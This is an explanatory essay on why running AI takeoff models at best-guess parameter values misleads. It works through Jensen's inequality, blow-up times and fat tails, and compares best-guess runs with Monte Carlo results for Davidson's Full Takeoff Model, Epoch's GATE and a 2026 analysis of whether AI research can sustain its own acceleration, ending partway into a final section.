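# Why best-guess parameters mislead in nonlinear models of AI takeoff

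## Why a model run at central values need not give a central result

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that progress begins to drive further progress. A takeoff model is a set of equations for that feedback loop. It uses assumptions about research, computing power and automation to calculate when AI will automate its own research and how fast progress will be from then on. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

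Early forecasts of human-level AI needed few inputs, but each later addition to the models brought more numbers to estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the number of operations per second in the human brain. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report started instead from the computation needed to train a system like the brain, added an estimate of algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median of 2050. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the research group Epoch's GATE model then added a feedback loop in which automated research brings later milestones forward.

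Those numbers are the model's parameters. They include how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much a larger research workforce speeds up progress. Nobody knows their values precisely, so an honest modeller gives each one a range or, better, a probability distribution. There are then two ways to use the model.

The quick way to get a result from a model is a best-guess run, in which the modeller sets every parameter to a single central value and runs the model once. The central value may be the parameter's mean, its median, its most likely value or just a value the modeller picked, and these can differ widely if the distribution is lopsided. The slower way is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of outputs, which gives a mean,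 a median, or the share of runs in which some event happens. Modellers call this propagation because it carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the outputs.

A takeoff model run at best-guess parameter values need not land in the middle of the Monte Carlo results, because its output is far from a linear function of the parameters. If the output were linear, running the model with every parameter at its mean would give the mean of the results, and the simulation would only add error bars around it.

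### The feedback loop in one equation

A small model is enough to show the problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take their equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which one can think of as how much useful work AI gets from a given stock of chips, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

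Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same hardware, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting E = kA, where k is a constant, gives the feedback equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β = β(r − 1)

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When r is above 1, ε is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. The result is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone. When r equals 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and when r is below 1, growth fades. Published estimates of r have ranges that span 1.

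Dividing the feedback equation by A gives the growth rate, cA^ε, which rises with A. Its value today is g. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency, so g = 0.154 per month. Their central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give ε = 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

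Doublings that shrink by a constant factor have a peculiar property: infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The moment at which they run out is the blow-up time, T*. To find it, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up the time that each small gain in A takes. That time is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point, so the total from today's level A₀ to infinity is

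T* = ∫ dA / (cA^(1+ε)) = 1/(εcA₀^ε) = 1/(εg)

because g = cA₀^ε. At the central values this comes to 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.7 months, the figure that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. (A reader who adds up the shrinking doublings from a full 4.5 months will get 19 months. The equation gives less because growth already speeds up during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months.) Stopping the same sum at a finite level gives the whole path of capability:

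A(t) = A₀(1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

A blow-up time of 16.7 months means that the equation stops applying some time before month 17, after a burst of very fast growth. It does not mean that capability becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. He treats it as physicists often treat singularities, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before the blow-up date.

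The equation itself is also uncertain. Ord shows that a similar equation, dA/dt = A log(A), eventually grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Sampling ten thousand values of ε will not reveal this structural uncertainty. The rest of this section takes the equation as given and considers only uncertainty in ε.

### Averages of curved functions

Biologists call the basic mistake the fallacy of the average. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, illustrates it with an animal whose metabolic rate depends on its body temperature. At a steady 26°C, the animal's rate is 4.8 watts per kilogram. If its temperature alternates between 21°C at night and 31°C by day, the average temperature is still 26°C, but the average metabolic rate is lower. This is because the curve of metabolic rate against temperature bends downward in that region, so the rate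 falls more on cold nights than it rises on warm days. Near the animal's lower temperature limit, the curve bends upward, so the same swings would raise the average rate.

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, is the general statement. For an uncertain quantity X and a function f that curves upward,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the mean. The average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input. For a function that curves downward the sign turns round. The two sides are equal only when X does not vary or when f is a straight line over the range in question.

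How large is the difference? A standard approximation comes from expanding f around the mean μ of X. The first-order term drops out, since deviations above and below the mean cancel, and the squared term leaves the variance:

E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)Var(X)

The error of a best-guess run grows with the model's curvature, measured by the second derivative f″, and with the variance of the parameter. The error has the same sign as the curvature.

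To apply this to the feedback equation, suppose g is fixed at 0.154 per month and ε is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.39 or 0.68. The mean and median of ε are both 0.39, so the central value is the same by either measure.

| | Blow-up time (months) | Growth in A after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.10 | 64.9 | 2.6-fold | 4.4-fold | 8-fold |
| ε = 0.39 (best guess) | 16.7 | 3.1-fold | 7.3-fold | 26-fold |
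| ε = 0.68 | 9.5 | 4.3-fold | 67-fold | past blow-up |
| Mean of the three | 30.4 | 3.4-fold | 26-fold | infinite |

The best-guess run gives a wait of 16.7 months, but the mean wait is about 30 months. The slow case is 48 months longer than the best guess and the fast case is only 7 months shorter, so the two do not cancel in the mean. The median wait is still 16.7 months.

Progress goes the other way. After nine months, capability is up 7-fold in the best-guess run, but the mean across the three cases is 26-fold because the fast case is close to its blow-up. By month 12 the fast case is past its blow-up and the mean is infinite, an artefact of using the equation beyond its range. It is more sensible to report that the model has stopped applying in one of the three cases by month 12, which readers could not tell from the best-guess run's 26-fold figure for that month.

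So the best-guess run understates both the mean wait and the mean progress, because the slow case dominates an average of waiting times and the fast case dominates an average of capabilities. Whether the run is too aggressive or too cautious therefore depends on the question. It is too aggressive for a planner who asks how long there is to prepare, and too cautious for one who asks how far AI might get by next year.

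In the three-value example, the second-order formula gives a mean wait of 22.8 months. This corrects the best guess in the right direction but covers less than half of the gap to the true mean of 30.4. Denny warns that the approximation can be badly off when the spread is wide. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, extends the expansion to the fourth order, which adds the skewness and the heaviness of the tails. That version gives 26.2 months, which is still too low. The second-order formula is accurate when the spread is narrow. For example, if ε were equally likely to be 0.34, 0.39 or 0.44, the formula and the true mean would both come to 16.8 months, close to the best guess.

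Bounds can be more useful than an approximation here. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) proves that the gap always lies between two multiples of the variance, which depend on the shape of the function over the range of X. For the three-value example, the formula puts the mean wait between 20 and 41 months, and even the lower bound is above the best-guess figure. The upper bound depends on the smallest value ε can take and goes to infinity as that value approaches zero.

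Denny's remedy for a wide spread is to draw many values at random, run each through the unchanged formulas, and average the outputs. This is Monte Carlo simulation with one parameter. About thirty draws are enough in his setting, but takeoff models need many more because a few extreme runs can account for much of the average.

### When the median survives

The median wait in the example did not move because the model has one uncertain parameter and its output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as that parameter increases. Half of the parameter's probability lies on each side of its median. Such a model may stretch one half and squeeze the other, but it keeps them on opposite sides of the output at the median input, so that output is the median output. A single run is therefore enough to find the median output, provided the central value is the median and not, say, the mean of a skewed distribution.

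If a model's output rises and then falls as an input increases, running it at the median input need not give the median output. For example, suppose an animal's median temperature is exactly at the peak of its performance curve. A best-guess run would give its maximum performance, even though it does worse at any other temperature.

The more serious failure for takeoff models occurs when several parameters are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three factors that must exceed 1: the return to R&D, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to more efficient algorithms. As an invented example, each factor could be 0.5, 1.1 or 1.7 with equal probability. Each has a median of 1.1, so a best-guess run gives 1.1 × 1.1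 × 1.1 = 1.33, which is above the threshold. If the factors are independent, the median across the 27 equally likely combinations is 0.94, which is below it.

The output rises with each of the three factors, so each one varied alone obeys the rule. When they vary together, a low value of one can offset a high value of another, so the median inputs need not give the median output. Here a low draw more than offsets a high one, because going from 1.1 to 0.5 divides the product by 2.2, while going from 1.1 to 1.7 multiplies it by only about 1.5. The mean of the 27 products is 1.33, which exactly matches the best-guess result because the factors are independent. The best-guess run therefore gets the mean right and the median wrong, the reverse of the result for the blow-up time.

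A model run with median dates as inputs also need not give the median date for takeoff. If a takeoff needs two independent developments, each with a median date of 2030, a best-guess run would put the takeoff in 2030, but the chance that both have arrived by then is one in four.

### Yes-or-no questions

Some of the most important questions about takeoff have yes-or-no answers, such as whether progress will accelerate once AI does all the research. In the feedback equation with positive β, the answer depends only on whether r is above 1.

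The output is now a step function of r, equal to 0 when r is at most 1 and to 1 when r is greater. Its average over the uncertainty in r is the probability of an acceleration. A best-guess run evaluates the function at a single value of r, so it can return only 0 or 1. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 2.0. The best-guess run uses the central value, 1.4, and gives an acceleration, but it doesn't show the one-in-six chance that there will be none.

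Near the threshold, a small change in the central value can reverse the best-guess result while barely changing the probability of acceleration. If the same range is shifted down so that its centre is 1.01, the probability of acceleration is 51%, and the best-guess run still predicts acceleration. With the centre at 0.99, the probability is 49%, but the best-guess run predicts no acceleration. Two modellers who agree almost perfectly about the evidence could therefore publish opposite headline results. The curvature formula doesn't help here, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and so has no curvature to measure.

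A best-guess run can also point to the less likely outcome. In the three-factor product, it gives 1.33, which means yes, but only 11 of the 27 combinations exceed 1, so the probability of a yes is 41%.

Real estimates can be this close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion requires two separate returns ratios to exceed 1, and the 95% intervals of both contain 1. The paper also cautions that the share of runs in which something happens depends on the distributions the modeller chose, as it does in any Monte Carlo analysis. That share is a real-world probability only to the extent that those distributions are sound.

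### Extreme values and linked parameters

Using only three values of ε hides what happens near zero. Let ε be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.78, which again centres it on 0.39. The best-guess wait and the median wait are both still 16.7 months. But the chance of waiting longer than t months is about 8.3/t for all but the shortest waits, which gives 14% for more than five years and 1.4% for more than fifty. A tail that thins out this slowly is called a fat tail, and its extreme values can dominate the mean or, as here, make it infinite. By comparison, an exponential waiting time with the same median has an 8% chance of exceeding five years and about one chance in 70 billion of exceeding fifty. Li and colleagues prove that the 1/t pattern appears whenever values of ε just above zero have positive probability density, even if an explosion is certain to come eventually. In a Monte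 Carlo simulation, the average then keeps creeping upward as the number of runs grows and never settles, so a modeller who sees this should report the median and the chance of exceeding particular dates instead.

Uncertain parameters are correlated when learning the value of one changes what we should believe about another. A simulation that draws each parameter separately assumes no correlation. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1.10 or 1.70, and β is equally likely to be 0.71 or 1.31, which keeps the central values at 1.40 and 1.01. If the two are independent, ε = λ − β is positive in three of the four combinations, so the chance of an explosion is 75%. If high λ always goes with high β, ε is always 0.39 and the explosion is certain. If high λ always goes with low β, ε is either 0.99 or −0.21 and the chance is 50%. All three cases have the same parameter ranges and the same best-guess run.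 Nuclear engineers face a version of this problem when several components share one uncertain failure rate. An analyst who fits both λ and β to the same historical record should expect an error in one to bring an error in the other.

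## The Full Takeoff Model: one best-guess run against ten thousand sampled runs

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a takeoff model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with results from both a best-guess run and a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. Newer data have made its predicted dates obsolete, but readers can still use it to compare the two methods on a full-sized model. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a human professional counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

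### From training compute to a date

The Full Takeoff Model starts with the amount of computation needed to train AGI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Davidson's central value, which built on Cotra's biological anchors, was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so the model tracks "effective compute", or software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent.

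The takeoff starts with AI that can do 20% of tasks and ends with AGI. Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting AI, a gap of four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. The relation between brain size and IQ suggested a gap of about two, and the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about five.

How fast AI developers cross the gap depends first on investment. In the model, investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Research spending also rises. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending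 on software research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The software figure is the model's returns to research, r.

The last part of the model is a feedback loop in which, as training runs grow, AI takes over more of the research that improves chips and algorithms. When AI has automated half of the research tasks, human researchers can focus on the other half, so research output at least doubles. How much further it rises depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the automated ones.

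Davidson first estimated the length of the takeoff roughly, counting only human investment. Effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the takeoff would last 8 years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years, and adding automated research then cut it to 5 years, the best-guess result.

In his comparison with Cotra's forecast, Davidson gave 2044 as the best-guess date for full automation. He added that developers might manage with a smaller training run if they let the AI think for longer, which brings the date forward by about five years. This probably explains why *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 as the model's original date at Davidson's settings.

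### What the sampled runs gave

The simulation's published results include these figures for the general economy:

| | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate 100% of tasks | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 |
| Median | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 2046.5 | 2051.5 | 5.1 |
| 80th percentile | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 |
| 90th percentile | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

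AGI has almost the same dates as full automation, with a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2043, a mean of 2051 and a 90th percentile of 2100 or later. Full automation differs only in that it also requires enough computing power to replace every human worker, and this requirement rarely delays it in the model.

The best-guess run's date, whether taken as 2040 or 2044, is a fairly good estimate of the median, falling within about three years of 2043. It is far from the mean, though, and a single date cannot show that the middle 80% of the runs range from 2029 to beyond the end of the century.

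The mean of 2051 is itself too early, because it almost certainly counts the 11% of runs in which AI cannot automate everything before 2100 as if they finished in 2100. The table does not state how these runs are counted, but the mean can be estimated by joining the published percentiles with straight lines. The estimate is about 2053 if the unfinished runs count as 2100 and about 2047 if they are left out. The published mean is closer to the first, and straight lines make both estimates slightly too late.

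That makes the mean depend on where the simulation stops. If all the unfinished runs reached AGI in 2200, the mean would be about 2062. If some never reached it, there would be no finite mean. The median is 2043 in every case, because the unfinished runs all come after it. Counting only the runs that reach AGI by 2100 lowers the median to about 2041.

### Why the typical takeoff was shorter than the best guess

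The best-guess run did worse on takeoff duration. It gave 5 years, about 70% more than the simulation's median of 2.9. It also did not show that about 15% of the simulated takeoffs last less than a year and 10% last more than 12.5 years. All the durations are for runs that reach full automation by 2100.

Nearly every best guess was the median of its parameter's distribution, so the central values were not simply to blame. Davidson gave each of these parameters a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. The simulation drew half of its samples from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value, spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale. The exception was the training requirement, which came from a slightly modified version of Cotra's distribution.

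Some combinations of these draws contradict what people could already observe. Suppose AGI needs 10^30 FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude. AI that can do 20% of tasks would then need only 10^24 FLOP, less than the largest training run had already used, yet AI in 2023 could not do 20% of tasks. Davidson therefore had the simulation keep the training requirement and redraw the other parameters whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the large gaps, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff fell from 5 years to about 4.

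The rest of the difference arose because the sampled values for how much easier AI research is to automate than other work are skewed. In the best-guess run it is only slightly easier. In some of the sampled runs it is much easier, so AI has already taken over most of the research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Takeoff is quick in those runs, which lowers the median to about 3 years.

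Neither effect is visible in a best-guess run. The first shows that propagating uncertainty can do more than spread results around a centre, because sampling whole sets of parameters makes the modeller notice which sets are impossible. A best guess for the gap can be reasonable on its own and still be too large once the modeller rules those sets out.

Davidson also made fast growth of spending in one area of AI strongly correlated with fast growth in the others, and a high training requirement moderately correlated with a large gap and with slower growth in investment. He thought he had probably made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme results, but he also never sampled outside the conservative and aggressive values, which understates them. The documentation for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, instead describes those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles,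 which would put a tenth of the draws for each parameter outside them. The difference affects the tails but barely changes the medians.

The numbers also vary between published versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. In his final estimate, Davidson kept the median at 3 years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He made that adjustment by eye, to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the equations leave out and that sampling within the model therefore could not capture.

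### Subtracting median dates

A reader who has only the median dates might subtract 2038.3 from 2043.3 and conclude that a typical takeoff lasts 5.0 years. The median duration in the same table is 2.9. Both are correct, and three invented runs show how this can happen:

| | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2030 | 2043 | 13 |
| Run B | 2038 | 2039 | 1 |
| Run C | 2041 | 2044 | 3 |
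| Median | 2038 | 2043 | 3 |
| Mean | 2036.3 | 2042.0 | 5.7 |

The median start comes from run B, the median end from run A and the median duration from run C. No run has a takeoff from 2038 to 2043. Means are more consistent with each other, because the mean duration equals the mean end minus the mean start if all three columns cover the same runs.

In Davidson's simulation, the gap between the median start and end dates is longer than the median takeoff mainly because a few takeoffs are very long. Each run's end date is its start date plus the length of its takeoff. Adding these lengths moves the median date by roughly the average length among the runs near the middle, and one 12-year takeoff counts as much in an average as four 3-year takeoffs. Subtracting the median dates therefore gives something closer to the mean duration than to the median. The published figures fit this well. For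 the general economy, the subtraction gives 5.0 years and the mean duration is 5.1. For tasks in AI research, the subtraction gives 6.2 years, the mean duration is 6.5 and the median is 4.3.

A smaller part of the discrepancy comes from the 11% of runs that do not finish by 2100, because they count towards the dates but not the durations. Including them would raise the median duration to only about 3.5 years, even if all of them had long takeoffs.

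Takeoffs tend to be slower when AGI comes late, which the medians alone don't show. The two dates are 1.9 years apart at the 10th percentile and 11.5 years apart at the 80th. Davidson gives two reasons. If AGI is easy to train, the gap cannot be large, because it has to fit between today's systems and AGI. And if AGI comes early, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by raising that share.

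Someone planning for a takeoff who inferred five years of warning from the median dates would get less than that in about two-thirds of the runs that finish by 2100. To find the typical duration, an analyst has to calculate the duration within each run and then take the median.

### Which inputs mattered most

Many people thought Davidson's training requirement was too high, so he repeated the simulation with a distribution whose median was 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, leaving the other inputs unchanged. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The 90th percentile for the date moved the most, from 2100 or later to 2055. This one input therefore accounted for much of the chance that AGI would not arrive this century.

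The parameter-importance analysis supported the same conclusion. It moved each parameter in turn from its conservative to its aggressive value, with the others at their best guesses, and compared the resulting takeoffs. The training requirement mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, how much a larger research effort speeds up progress, and the returns to software research.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". The analysis holds all the other parameters at their best guesses, so it misses any effect that appears only when two parameters are extreme together. "Aggressive" also has no single meaning in this model. For a given training requirement, narrowing the gap makes the takeoff faster but delays AGI, because AI starts to help with research later. Setting every parameter to its aggressive value therefore does not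 give the earliest possible AGI date.

### GATE: wide ranges around a single run

Two years later Epoch AI, which had written the code for Davidson's model, released a more elaborate model of its own. *GATE* (2025) describes it as an integrated assessment model, climate economists' term for a model that joins an economy to a physical system. GATE instead joins the economy to AI development. Computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more computing power. Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow, while in GATE an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

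GATE has dozens of parameters, each with a default value and most with a range. Some of the important ones are:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to train AGI (FLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Gap, as a share of the distance from the largest 2025 training run to AGI | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Largest possible gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 10^8-fold |
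| How easily tasks substitute for one another (lower means worse bottlenecks) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

Measuring the gap as a share of the distance to AGI neatly solves the problem that Davidson handled by redrawing. The largest training run in early 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default AGI requirement, so the default gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude. If AGI needs only 10^33 FLOP, the gap automatically shrinks to 4.0, and it can never be larger than the whole distance.

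However, the ranges don't affect the default run. Epoch AI's online documentation gives a much wider range than the paper for the largest possible gain in software efficiency, from 100-fold to 10^12-fold, with the same default of 10,000-fold. The highest plausible value is 10,000 times the paper's, but the default forecast is identical.

GATE's users can change any parameter by hand, or they can load a preset with the median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. Users can easily mistake these presets for percentiles of the forecast. Epoch AI names four parameters as the most important: the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. If these were independent, the chance that all four fell in their most favourable 5% would be one in 160,000. So on GATE's own ranges, a run with every parameter at an extreme is far more extreme than a 5th- or 95th-percentile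 outcome. The presets can still miss views that informed people hold. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, found the parameters very different from what he thought likely and asked for presets closer to views like his.

The model's optional "uncertainty add-on" makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to automate. The planner might begin with a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at four-fifths and a 20% chance that all tasks will be automated. In the simulation itself, automation always reaches the highest level on the planner's list, which in this example is full automation. The add-on shows how doubt among investors would slow AI down, but each run still produces a single path, so it doesn't show how much doubt a reader should have about the result.

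Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecast, and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for numbers. For example, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, the default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Allowing for investors' doubts and for research benefits that AI companies cannot capture lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. The fault probably lies in the equations, which assume an all-powerful planner. A Monte Carlo simulation of GATE would give a distribution of growth rates, but every run would keep that assumption.

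### When the inputs go out of date

The dates from the Full Takeoff Model have moved by more than a decade since 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data. One such revision, *Takeoff speeds update*, accounts for effective compute having grown about 12-fold a year, rather than the roughly 2.5-fold the original model expected. It also lowers the estimated training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP because AI could already do some AI research tasks. The revised model puts full automation in 2027 or 2028 in its central scenario, 2026 in its aggressive one, and 2035 in its conservative one.

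GATE shows a smaller shift. With its median parameters, it gives AGI in 2034, six years earlier than Davidson's model originally did, although its training requirement is slightly higher. The difference comes partly from starting values that reflect the much larger AI industry of 2025, and partly from a planner who invests enormous sums at once. GATE's training requirement still rests on Cotra's 2020 estimate, so reducing it, as the revision of Davidson's model did, would presumably bring GATE's date forward as well.

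Monte Carlo simulation propagates uncertainty, but it does not correct out-of-date inputs. Davidson's 10,000 runs assumed the same slow growth in effective compute as his best-guess run, and their median of 2043 was just as far from the revised dates. But the simulation did show that full automation could come much earlier. It gave a 10% chance before 2030, or more than 25% in the version with the lower training requirement, while the best-guess run gave only a date around 2040.

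Even with better data, uncertainty still has to be propagated through the model. The revised model's mean date is 2030, two or three years after its central scenario, because the late outcomes still lie further from the centre than the early ones.

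## Two conditions that must both hold: a 2026 estimate of whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE give dates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI instead asks whether AI research can keep accelerating without adding chips or human researchers. His best-guess run, published in October 2026, gives a yes, but when he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, the answer was yes in 49% of the draws. The model has only six inputs and two formulas, so we can trace the source of the difference.

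### Two ways for the loop to stall

Most models measure AI software with a single number, A. Chan and colleagues point out that this number combines doing old tasks with less computing and doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, and it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Tadepalli separates them into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency. Computing here means running trained models (inference), not training new ones.

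A grows by the same kind of equation as before, dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β), where R is research output and δ is a constant. As A rises, the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). Either a shortage of this labour or the remaining human-only tasks can hold research back.

Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and automating more tasks only spreads them more thinly. Without capability gains, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited computing, research output cannot exceed

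L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the human research workforce and α is the automated share of tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all. At the best guess of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most 6 times the output of the humans alone, and automating 90% allows about 370 times.

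In the long run, research output grows at the slower of these two rates, as A^η or as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate of A is δR^λ A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if λ times the smaller exponent is greater than β. Dividing by β gives two conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the returns to research r applied to inference efficiency. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If either is below 1, a high value of the other cannot make up for it.

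### Six inputs

Nobody can measure λ, β, η and μ separately, because A has no natural unit. But if A grew at a steady rate g_A while research input grew at a rate g_R, the equation requires βg_A = λg_R, and the unknowns cancel:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency. Tadepalli gives all growth rates in log points per year, so a rate of g means growth by a factor of e^g. His best guess for g_ν is 0.92, or 2.5-fold growth a year. For g_R he uses the growth in staff at frontier AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year.

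The automated share of AI research can't be observed directly, so the 2026 estimate of its growth is based on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a growth rate of g_h = 1.93 per year. The software share s is the part of this growth that comes from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. The tail index k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. The share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 60% of the remaining human work if k = 1.31, but only 30% if k = 0.52.

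| Input | Best guess | Range and distribution | Median of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02, log-normal | 0.92 |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15, log-uniform | 0.86 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36, log-normal | 1.93 |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71, uniform | 0.51 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87, log-uniform | 0.99 |
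| Substitution elasticity, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83, uniform | 0.415 |

On a logarithmic scale, a log-normal distribution is bell-shaped and a log-uniform distribution is flat. The ranges for the two log-normal inputs are 95% intervals, while the other ranges are hard limits.

Putting the inputs through the two formulas gives these results:

| | Best-guess run | Run at the input medians | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
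|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, r_C | 3.45 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

### Best guesses that are not medians

The best-guess run gives an r_C of 3.45, but about three-quarters of the draws give a lower value because of how the central values were chosen. The best guess for σ is 73% of the way up its uniform range, and the best guess for k is 72% of the way up its range on a logarithmic scale. Both choices raise r_C. Setting σ alone to its median lowers r_C to 2.30, and setting k alone to its median lowers it to 2.60. The best guess for the software share is below its median, which lowers r_C slightly. With all three at their medians, r_C is 1.93.

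Both best guesses are reasonable. The σ value of 0.61 comes from GATE, whose default of −0.65 expresses the same assumption on another scale. Tadepalli then extended the range down to zero because one study of large AI experiments suggests that computing and research labour cannot replace each other at all. For k, he fitted the distribution to METR tasks longer than four hours, only 15 of which have measured human times. Fitting it to tasks longer than one hour instead gives 0.52, the bottom of the range. In both cases he chose a best guess and then a range that also covers less favourable evidence, so the best guess need not be in the middle of the range.

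The run at the input medians still gives a value slightly below the draws' median of 2.01, because σ enters the formula as 1/(1 − σ), which stretches the top half of its range. Moving σ from its median to the top of the range multiplies r_C by 3.4, while moving it to the bottom divides r_C by only 1.7. When several factors skewed this way vary together, the median of their product is slightly higher than the product of their medians. The first effect is far larger here, so most of the difference between 3.45 and 2.01 would disappear if the best-guess run used medians.

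Using the input medians would not change the answer, since 1.93 is also above 1, but the lower centre makes the capability condition fail more often. If the draws of r_C had the same spread around a median of 3.45, the condition would hold in about 97% of draws instead of 85%, and both conditions would hold in about 55% instead of 49%.

Most of the gap between a yes and 49% therefore comes from efficiency, where the best guess is the median. That best guess, an r_E of 1.07, is so close to the threshold that 44% of the draws fall below it.

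### The smaller of two uncertain numbers

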